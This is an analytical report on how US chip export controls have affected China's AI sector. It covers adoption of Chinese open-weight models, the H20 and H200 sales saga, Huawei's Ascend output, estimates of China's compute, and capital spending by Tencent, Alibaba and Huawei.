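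Even a clean result would show only that more people were interested in AI code. Forking a project takes one click, and many people who do it never change a line. A Chinese developer who forks Meta's Llama counts the same as one who forks Qwen, so more forks would not necessarily mean that Chinese labs became more open. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations. James Evans, a co-author of the study, is also a part-time visiting researcher at Google, which sells closed models and releases open ones.

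### Research on using less compute

The same study counts research papers on efficiency, which bears on whether Chinese researchers in general, and not only DeepSeek's engineers, turned towards methods that save compute. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for terms in six areas: making models smaller, cheap fine-tuning, faster inference, cheaper training, lower memory use, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each area they calculated

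change = (Chinese count − American count) − (Chinese count − American count in the third quarter of 2022)

After the first chip controls, China gained on the United States in several of these areas, including cheap fine-tuning, inference and smaller models, as the scarcity argument predicts. However, the calculation compares the number of papers in each area, not their share of each country's AI research. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. Later China publishes 2,000 and the United States 1,500, with a tenth of each still on efficiency. China's measured lead rises from 0 to 50 papers, although neither country has shifted its attention. According to Jin and colleagues' figures, Chinese AI research grew much faster than American research, and this difference could explain much of the result.

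The study also counts each author separately, so a paper by ten people in China adds ten to the Chinese total, and larger Chinese teams would look like more Chinese research. The baseline quarter ended two months before the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers in every country a reason to study how to run large models cheaply. The share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency would be a better test of whether the controls changed what Chinese researchers work on.

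### How widely people use Chinese open models

People have adopted Chinese open-weight models quickly. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31% of all tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. ifeng Tech's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of OpenRouter's report, says that seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are Chinese and that those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens.

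News reports on Chinese and American token shares need careful reading. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.0 trillion for American ones in the week of 5 October. But OpenRouter handled 172 trillion tokens that week, so the two figures leave out 66 trillion, probably because they cover only the most popular models. The Chinese share of all tokens was therefore at least 50%, not the 82% suggested by comparing the two figures. Based on Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, the share was at least 53% in the week to 22 November.

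Token counts also overstate how much people rely on these models. AI agents send their earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, so an average agent request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests. Much of the traffic also goes to a single product. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* show one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.8 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December, down 28% from the previous week.

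Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter but account for about a quarter of the tokens, so they must cost roughly eight to ten times as much per token as open models. Developers seem to use cheap open models for bulk work and pay more for closed ones where quality matters. OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most. The figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

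Outside OpenRouter, adoption varies by setting. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the two countries mention Chinese open models at similar rates, but that American patents rarely mention Qwen or DeepSeek. They suspect that companies use the models but avoid saying so for legal and political reasons. Publication delays may also contribute, since the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, and few Americans had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025.

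Graylin and Rosenwasser use the OpenRouter figures to argue that American restrictions may have backfired by forcing China to build cheap, open models and give them away. They note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But hardly anyone on OpenRouter was using Chinese models in late 2024, when the chip controls had already been in force for two years. OpenRouter attributes the later rise to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents at a low price. The restrictions may have contributed to that, but the traffic figures can't show whether they did.

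### Beijing's support for openness, and its limits

China's leaders now endorse open models publicly. In a speech at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, quoted by Jin and colleagues, Xi Jinping urged all countries to support open-source work and share their advances. But in July, the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese labs release weights.

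The ministry published a draft on 16 October. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, it would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26 more. Of the 40, 23 concern AI. According to a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), the draft would restrict a large model that meets any of three conditions: training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong counts it among the top ten.

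The draft restricts open models much less than closed ones. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the draft would not cover technology already in the public domain. A lab that wants to publish a new restricted model would get a licence almost automatically. Selling access through an app or programming interface would need no licence, but a company installing a restricted closed model in a foreign customer's data centre would have to apply for one. Beijing's draft therefore gives Chinese labs another reason to publish their weights.

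The draft would also give Beijing advance notice of major releases. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since 16 October, before any final rule. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a report, from an account linked to the state broadcaster, that both companies had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad. The article also describes a ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as "core data". If Beijing comes to see open models as a security risk, it could use the same system to stop their release.

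A Chinese lab may also choose on its own to stop releasing weights. Alibaba published more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba was under chip controls both times, so the controls alone can't explain the change. A company that believes its model is good enough to sell has less reason to give it away, and Meta had already made the same change without any shortage of chips. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month, when it was the best open-weight model available. Moonshot lacks a large cloud business like the one Alibaba can use to serve its customers, so having others run the model may matter more to smaller labs.

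## The 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 and the growth of Chinese AI chips

A lab that publishes its model weights can leave some of the work of serving customers to other companies, which use their own chips, but it has to find its own chips for training. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could still sell in China. Washington reversed the ban that summer, and since then Beijing has done more than Washington to keep Nvidia chips that American rules allow out of China. Chinese chipmakers have raised their output quickly, but their total output still provides much less computing power than Chinese companies have tried to buy from Nvidia.

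### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the export limits of October 2023. The chip is slow at arithmetic but very fast at moving data in and out of memory, so ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than an H100 for answering users' queries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. On 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The government's reason was that buyers might use H20s in a supercomputer, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also stopped sales of AMD's MI308 to China. Nvidia put the cost of unsold H20s and unneeded supplies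 at $4.5 billion in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report.

In July the Trump administration reversed the ban under a deal that gave the US government 15% of the revenue, according to Business Standard. Chinese officials then began to discourage purchases. On 31 July regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track H20s or switch them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes official notices urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia's new licences brought in only about $60 million, little more than 1% of what the ban had cost it.

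Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that in September China's cyberspace regulator also told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can run AI. Nvidia had designed the chip to avoid the American restrictions.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China. Chinese companies ordered more than two million of them, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. But in January customs officials told their agents not to let H200s into the country, and other officials told companies not to buy any unless necessary, The Standard reported. The Decoder (2026) described a possible compromise in which a company would have to buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips along with its H200s.

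H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By then Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that these were meant as temporary relief for companies short of training chips. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

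Those reports are hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, that would be only 120,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or it sold them in an earlier quarter, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources said.

### Which government kept the chips out

A Chinese company can get one of these chips only if the US government allows the export and the Chinese government allows the import. The two governments changed their policies at different times, so the dates show which one was blocking sales in each period.

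| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | What Nvidia sold or delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until April 2025 | H20 allowed | Purchases allowed | About 1.5 million H20s |
| April to July 2025 | H20 blocked | Purchases allowed | No H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter to late July |
| August to December 2025 | H20 licences granted | Officials discourage purchases | About $60 million of H20s |
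| January to July 2026 | H200 licences case by case | Customs turns H200s away | Negligible deliveries |
| August to October 2026 | H200 licences case by case | Limited purchases allowed | About 10,000 H200s each for several large companies |
| Since November 2026 | H200 licences case by case | No approval for large imports | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

For about four months, only Washington blocked sales of the H20. Chinese companies had bought an average of 83,000 a month since October 2023, so at that rate they missed out on roughly 330,000 chips. Those chips have about as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, which is less than 2% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. This comparison understates the loss for inference because it leaves out the H20's fast memory.

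After August 2025, Beijing was the main obstacle to H20 sales, though perhaps not the only one. In November, Nvidia's finance chief blamed the lack of large orders on both geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

American bans may also have changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the Chinese government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. In its view, the controls persuaded companies to buy Chinese chips by making them fear losing their foreign supply.

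The H200 orders count against that argument. Eight months after losing access to the H20, Chinese companies still tried to buy two million H200s, so fear of another ban had not deterred them from ordering Nvidia's chips. Their own government restrained them, perhaps partly because of earlier American bans.

The US has also never lifted its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that unofficial sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in late October, compared with about 6 million for a server with eight H200s. The policy changes therefore help separate the US and Chinese governments' effects on the supply of mid-range chips, but not on the supply of the best ones.

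### How much Chinese output grew

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is four times the maximum that US officials gave for Huawei's advanced chips. Foreign parts probably explain some of the difference. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled some of these parts and smuggled in others.

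Counting chips may overstate the growth, because the new Ascend 950 contains less silicon than the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips of 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or 0.59 each, while a 910C is worth 0.77 by ChinaTalk's figures. If every Ascend of 2025 had been a 910C, Huawei's output of computing power would have grown by 43%, compared with 88% for the number of chips. Some were weaker 910Bs, so the true growth was higher.

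Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others also make AI chips. Alibaba's chip unit has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but most are far weaker than Huawei's. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power of all Chinese AI chips.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. The second, the Ascend 970, is due in late 2028 and would come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area by then, so most of the improvement would have to come from using larger pieces of silicon, or more of them, in each chip. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its next system connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although data travelling between distant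 chips may be slowed by congestion on shared links.

People often measure the Chinese response by market share instead, but that share can rise even if Chinese companies sell no more chips. Suppose a country buys 70 foreign chips and 30 domestic ones a year. If foreign deliveries fall to 30, the domestic share rises from 30% to 50%, while buyers get 40% fewer chips. CSIS cites a projection by the research company TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Their share has grown both because domestic output rose and because legal imports of Nvidia's chips fell.

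It is also unclear how much of the growth the H20 ban caused. Huawei had been making the 910B and 910C since early 2024, over a year before the ban, and Chinese companies had bought much of the foreign memory for later Ascend chips by December 2024. The ban sent Huawei more customers, but Epoch AI thinks that memory, rather than demand, limits Huawei's production in 2026. Extra orders can pay for new factories and better designs, but they can't raise output much this year.

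The evidence that the controls sped up Chinese industry is stronger for chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had only 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of state support. CSIS reports that their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. A shrinking market can't explain this increase, because many American toolmakers were still selling more to China each year. But much of the new Chinese equipment probably went to plants that make older kinds of chips, which do little for AI labs.

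### Models that run on Chinese chips

Chinese labs can use Chinese chips more easily for inference than for training. In training, thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and bad software can leave much of their computing power unused. Inference needs fewer chips at a time, and different chips can handle different parts of it. Processing the user's text takes mostly arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. Huawei therefore makes a version of the Ascend 950 for each job, and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the version that generates answers.

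DeepSeek has used Huawei's Ascend chips mainly for inference. According to Epoch AI, it tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek says Ascend 950s now handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash. That covers only part of the work of serving the model, and DeepSeek could have trained it on other chips.

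Meituan, a food-delivery company, makes the strongest claim to have done a full training run on Chinese chips, for its LongCat 2.0 model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the company could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic AI chips, as it says it did. The chips would have provided enough computing power. Even if they were only as good as Ascend 910Bs, they would equal about 16,800 H100s, eight times the number of H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. Keeping 50,000 chips working together would have been harder. If Meituan managed that, Chinese chips can handle a full training run, but a comparison with Nvidia would also need to include the extra time and engineers it took.

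The Chinese government seems to make the same distinction between training and inference. AsiaOne cites a July report that officials would let companies buy some H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. A shortage of Western chips could help Chinese chips most by improving this software. Labs that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips report the faults they find, and Huawei fixes them, so the next lab has less trouble. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun but could eventually make Huawei's chips perform better than their specifications suggest.

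### Tools, yields and memory

Without the best chip-printing machines, Chinese factories can't make transistors as small as TSMC's. SMIC's most advanced process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. CSIS mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a machine of the banned type, partly from old components, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce such machines in useful numbers before 2030.

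SMIC also wastes more of what it makes. Asia Society, in an article arguing for tighter controls, says SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield (the share of chips that work). If the extra cost applies to each wafer, before faulty chips are thrown out, a working chip costs SMIC more than four times what it costs TSMC.

Low yields are probably why Huawei made the 950 smaller. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with D defects per square centimetre, the chance that a piece of silicon of area A has none is

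yield = e^(−D × A)

The 910C has two processors of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 4. If a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, for example, 26% of the larger processors and 45% of the smaller ones would work. Using smaller processors gives Huawei more working silicon from each wafer but makes each chip weaker.

Memory is a tighter limit for now. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind. The foreign stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly.

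Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, all from Ascend chips. It is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Epoch AI calculated in November that it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That would give Colossus 2 nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the Chinese-made AI chips that ChinaTalk counted.

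### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up the chips that China has made, imported, smuggled and rented. Its count leaves out the H200s, which had not yet arrived.

| Source of compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
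| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.026 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The total is about 14% of the world's AI compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate that is close to this, with 15% for China and 70% for the United States. A colleague at ChinaTalk also got about 2.8 million by working backwards from what Chinese labs need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably too wide, because its limits are almost exactly the sums of the four lowest and the four highest figures, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction.

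Smuggling makes it hard to know how much the controls restrict China's supply of advanced chips. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips make up between about 12% and about half of the compute inside China. A single criminal case over $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised its median estimate of smuggled compute for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. If the high figures are right, Chinese labs have had a much larger supply of advanced chips than the rules were meant to allow.

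The figure for Chinese chips assumes that they perform to specification, but they probably don't because their software is weak.

### Whether Chinese chips made up for the loss

Chinese companies are making more AI chips and tools than before, probably in part because of the restrictions. But only the production that the restrictions caused can offset what the labs lost. Suppose that half of Huawei's output in 2026, or 440,000 H100-equivalents, would not exist without the restrictions. That is a generous assumption, because much of the output depends on earlier designs and stockpiled memory. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have provided about 2 million H100-equivalents. The extra Huawei chips would replace 22% of that.

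The orders are only a rough measure of the loss. They far exceeded what Nvidia had in stock, and companies that expect rationing often ask for more than they need. But without any restrictions, Chinese companies would also have bought Blackwells. The Council on Foreign Relations, which supports the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

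Prices also suggest that Huawei's Ascend chips haven't filled the gap. An H200 server cost about three times as much in China in October 2026 as a year earlier, even though Huawei was making nearly twice as many chips. Growing demand for AI explains some of the increase, but buyers with a good Chinese substitute would not have paid so much. Zhipu had to cap new subscriptions to its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number, which Asia Society takes as a sign of the shortage. The cap is weaker evidence, since a popular AI product can overwhelm its servers in any country.

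Beijing could reduce the shortage by letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, which would add about a third to the compute that ChinaTalk counted inside China. But this would also take customers from Huawei, so the government is leaving labs short of compute now to build a stronger chip industry later. The labs may have to wait a long time, because even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by 2030, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, fewer than the roughly 23 million that Nvidia will make in 2026.

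## Investment by Chinese companies and the state

Chinese companies and the state spend far more on AI now than before the first chip controls of October 2022. The controls may have prompted the increase, but most of it came in 2024 and 2026, when American companies were also spending much more. In 2025 a shortage of chips kept Tencent from spending as much as it had planned.

### Capital spending since 2021

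Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for things it will use for years, such as servers and data centres. The table compares the capex of Tencent and Alibaba with that of the four biggest American spenders. The Alibaba column starts in 2025, when the company announced a three-year AI investment plan.

| Year | Main restrictions | Tencent (billion yuan) | Alibaba (billion yuan) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta (billion dollars) | State funds and start-ups |
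|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 33.4 | – | About 130 | – |
| 2022 | October: first chip and tool controls | 18.0 | – | About 150 | – |
| 2023 | October: first expansion | 23.9 | – | About 150 | – |
| 2024 | December: second expansion | 76.8 | – | About 245 | Third national chip fund; Moonshot raises over $1 billion |
| 2025 | April: H20 ban, reversed in July | 79.2 | About 120 (year to September) | About 410 | National venture capital fund |
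| 2026 | January: H200 policy eased; November: rule on rented chips | 166.2 (nine months) | 145.1 (nine months) | Up to 740 (planned) | Zhipu and MiniMax sell shares in Hong Kong |

Tencent's capex hit its low point just before the controls, at 2.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2022, when it was cutting costs across the company. Spending then recovered slowly for a year and jumped in 2024. Capex in 2024 was more than four times the 2022 level, but only a little more than twice the 2021 level.

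Alibaba planned to invest over 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years. According to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, this was more than the company had spent on them in the previous ten years. The plan therefore raised average annual spending from under 38 billion yuan to about 127 billion. From April 2025 to September 2026, Alibaba's capex came to 244 billion yuan, or 64% of the planned sum in half the time.

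Alibaba announced the plan in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's emergence had spurred AI development in China. DeepSeek's success may therefore have prompted that round of spending more than any American rule did. The restrictions could still have contributed indirectly if they helped DeepSeek, but the evidence for that is mixed.

Other Chinese companies spent differently under the same controls. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, cut its capex from about 11 billion yuan in 2023 to about 8 billion in 2024. ByteDance doesn't publish full accounts, but press reports put its capex at around 150 billion yuan in 2025, nearly twice Tencent's.

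### The comparison with American companies

American companies could buy any chip they wanted, so their capital spending roughly shows how the AI boom alone would affect investment. It was flat in 2023 and rose by about 63% in 2024. The boom alone can therefore explain most of the change in Chinese spending in those years, although Tencent's spending rose much more steeply in 2024.

In 2025 the four American companies spent about 67% more than the year before, while Tencent spent 3% more. Tencent's capex then rose by 179% in the first nine months of 2026. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about 248 billion yuan, 3.2 times the 2024 figure. The American companies plan to spend about 3.0 times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. Tencent's spending would therefore have grown about as much as theirs over the two years, but later,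 which looks more like a delay than a burst of extra investment.

Alibaba has also been increasing its spending at close to the American rate. It spent 68% more between April and September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while the American plans imply a rise of up to 80% for the year.

Tencent's capex in 2025 and Alibaba's in the year to September 2025 still add up to only about $28 billion, or 7% of what the four American companies spent. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese labs lack compute because of both American export controls and limited capital. If he is right, even ending the controls completely would leave a large gap in compute, especially for start-ups.

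### State funds

China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, a second in October 2019 with 204 billion and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The second came five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, and the third came 19 months after the first American chip controls. Chan says these two waves of restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

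The dates fit his account, but they also fit a government that starts a new chip fund about every five years. The second fund was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so by this estimate the 2022 controls added at most 44 billion. The estimate is very rough because it uses only three funds, and the action against Huawei may have made the second one larger. Still, it suggests that the government would have raised much of the third fund's money without the 2022 controls.

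A fund's size is the amount investors have promised, which its managers may take many years to spend. The third chip fund, for example, runs until 2039. Chan mentions a newer national venture capital fund of $138 billion, but that figure includes money Beijing hopes to attract from local governments and private investors over 20 years. Robotics is one of the newer fund's main targets, so AI labs may receive little of its money.

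### Start-ups

Chinese AI start-ups have raised a lot of money by Chinese standards. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in February 2024 in a round led by Alibaba. In January 2026 Zhipu and MiniMax raised a combined total of about $1.2 billion by going public in Hong Kong. For comparison, Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single private round in September 2025.

Zhipu sold shares on the stock market a year after the US government put it on the Entity List, so that penalty did not shut it out. But it is hard to say whether the restrictions made investors more or less willing to pay. They protect Chinese labs from some American competition in China, which should attract investors, but they also make chips scarce, which should worry them. Since January 2025 the US government has also barred Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI companies. A lab might therefore raise less money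 because of the investment rules, even if the chip controls made it more attractive to investors.

Start-up funding also overlaps with capex. If Alibaba invests in Moonshot and Moonshot uses the money to rent Alibaba's servers, adding the investment to what Alibaba paid for those servers counts some of the same effort twice.

### Huawei's research budget since 2015

Huawei has the longest record of investment under US restrictions, because the US government put it on the Entity List in May 2019, more than three years before the general chip controls. The figures below are from its annual reports.

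| Year | Research spending (billion yuan) | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 59.6 | 395.0 | 15.1% |
| 2018 | 101.5 | 721.2 | 14.1% |
| 2019 | 131.6 | 858.8 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 141.9 | 891.4 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 142.7 | 636.8 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 161.5 | 642.3 | 25.1% |
| 2024 | 179.7 | 862.1 | 20.8% |

The yearly growth rate between two dates is

growth = (later spending / earlier spending)^(1 / years) − 1

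Huawei's research spending kept growing after the US added the company to its Entity List in 2019, but the listing did not lead to faster sustained growth. Spending rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or 19.4% a year. It jumped by 29.7% in 2019, then grew by only 7.1% a year through 2022, which brought the average for 2018 to 2022 to 12.3%. Huawei spent 161.5 billion yuan in 2022, 22% less than the roughly 206 billion it would have spent if the 2015 to 2018 rate had continued.

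Huawei's research spending looks more impressive when compared with its sales. Before 2019, research spending grew a little more slowly than sales. In 2021 sales fell by 29%, partly because Huawei had lost its best chip supplier and sold its Honor phone business, yet research spending rose slightly. If Huawei had spent the same share of sales on research in 2022 as in 2018, 14.1%, it would have spent about 91 billion yuan. It actually spent some 71 billion more.

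The old trend in research spending is the better guide to the restrictions' total effect, because Huawei would probably have had much higher sales without them. The share of revenue spent on research is a better guide to how hard the company tried after the restrictions hurt its sales. By these figures, Huawei tried much harder, but with less money than it would otherwise have had. The research budget also covers phones, network equipment and cars, so it doesn't show how much went into AI chips.

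### How spending can mislead

A company that can't buy enough chips may spend less than it wants to. In March 2025 Tencent planned to put a low-teens percentage of that year's revenue into capital expenditure. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) shows that it spent 10.5%. At 12% of revenue, it would have spent about 90 billion yuan instead of 79 billion. *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (Mo and Kim, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed the shortfall on difficulty getting advanced chips.

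Executives have an obvious reason to blame someone else for a missed target, but Tencent's accounts support Lau. The company generated 182.6 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook* (2026). It spent about 73 billion yuan buying back its own shares, almost as much as it spent on capex, so a shortage of money can't explain why it missed its target.

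The shortfall made the next year's growth look enormous. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% from a year earlier (东方财富网, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*, 2026), when it had spent only 13 billion. Compared with the last quarter of 2024, before the H20 ban, spending had risen 123% in almost two years.

Stockpiling can distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose a company that normally buys 100 chips a year expects a ban, so it buys 150 this year and 50 the next. Its spending rises by 50% and then falls by two-thirds, although it has bought the same number of chips as usual over the two years. Tencent spent 36.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, nearly half its total for that year, and much less in each quarter of 2025. That pattern fits stockpiling, but a company hurrying to add AI to its products could have spent the same way.

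Higher prices are a particular problem in the 2026 figures. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes a 75% rise in quarterly capex partly to more expensive chip components, and also to the timing of purchases and more spending on ordinary processors for AI agents. 陈 (2026), in *阿里最新财报*, reports that Alibaba gave similar reasons for a 60% rise in the following quarter. If equipment cost 40% more in the June quarter than a year earlier, for example, the 75% rise in spending would have bought only 25% more of it (1.75 / 1.4 = 1.25). The restrictions can themselves raise prices by making chips scarce, in which case higher spending is a sign of harm.

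The timing of purchases also makes single quarters unreliable. KrASIA's *Alibaba’s cloud growth comes with a rising AI bill* shows that Alibaba's capex fell from 38.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 26.9 billion in the March quarter of 2026, before rising to 67.7 billion. During that decline, Alibaba's chief executive called the 380-billion-yuan plan "a bit conservative", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. The decline could reflect a shortage of chips after the H20 ban, a gap between large orders, or both.

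Capex also leaves out a lot of AI spending. Rent for chips abroad is usually counted as a running cost. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's capex. Capex also excludes staff and the cost of answering users' questions. Alibaba's AI labs and applications lost 24.4 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026, partly because its Qwen app had become more expensive to run.

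These sums are starting to strain even the largest companies. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash at the end of June 2026 to 13.7 billion of net debt three months later. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. In November it warned that it might cut its long-term compute targets because of changing rules on computing power. If chips become easier to get, money could replace chip supply as the main limit on Chinese spending.

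### From spending to better models

The figures show that Chinese companies are investing heavily, and Huawei's show that a company under severe restrictions can choose to protect its research. But the money improves a model only if it buys working chips and the company uses enough of them for research and training, so training capacity can grow much less than spending. Suppose a company spends 179% more, as Tencent did, but pays 50% more for the same equipment. It gets 2.79 / 1.5 = 1.86 times as much equipment. If growing demand from users also forces it to cut the share it uses for training from 50% to 30%, it adds only 1.86 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.12 times as much training capacity as it added the year before.

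The second assumption is realistic. Tencent says it is buying compute for training, for its WorkBuddy agent and for cloud customers, and WorkBuddy alone processes over 100 trillion tokens a day. Alibaba rents much of its capacity to other companies, and its cloud revenue from them rose 64% in the September quarter. That revenue may help pay for later models, but servers running customers' software aren't training Alibaba's Qwen models.

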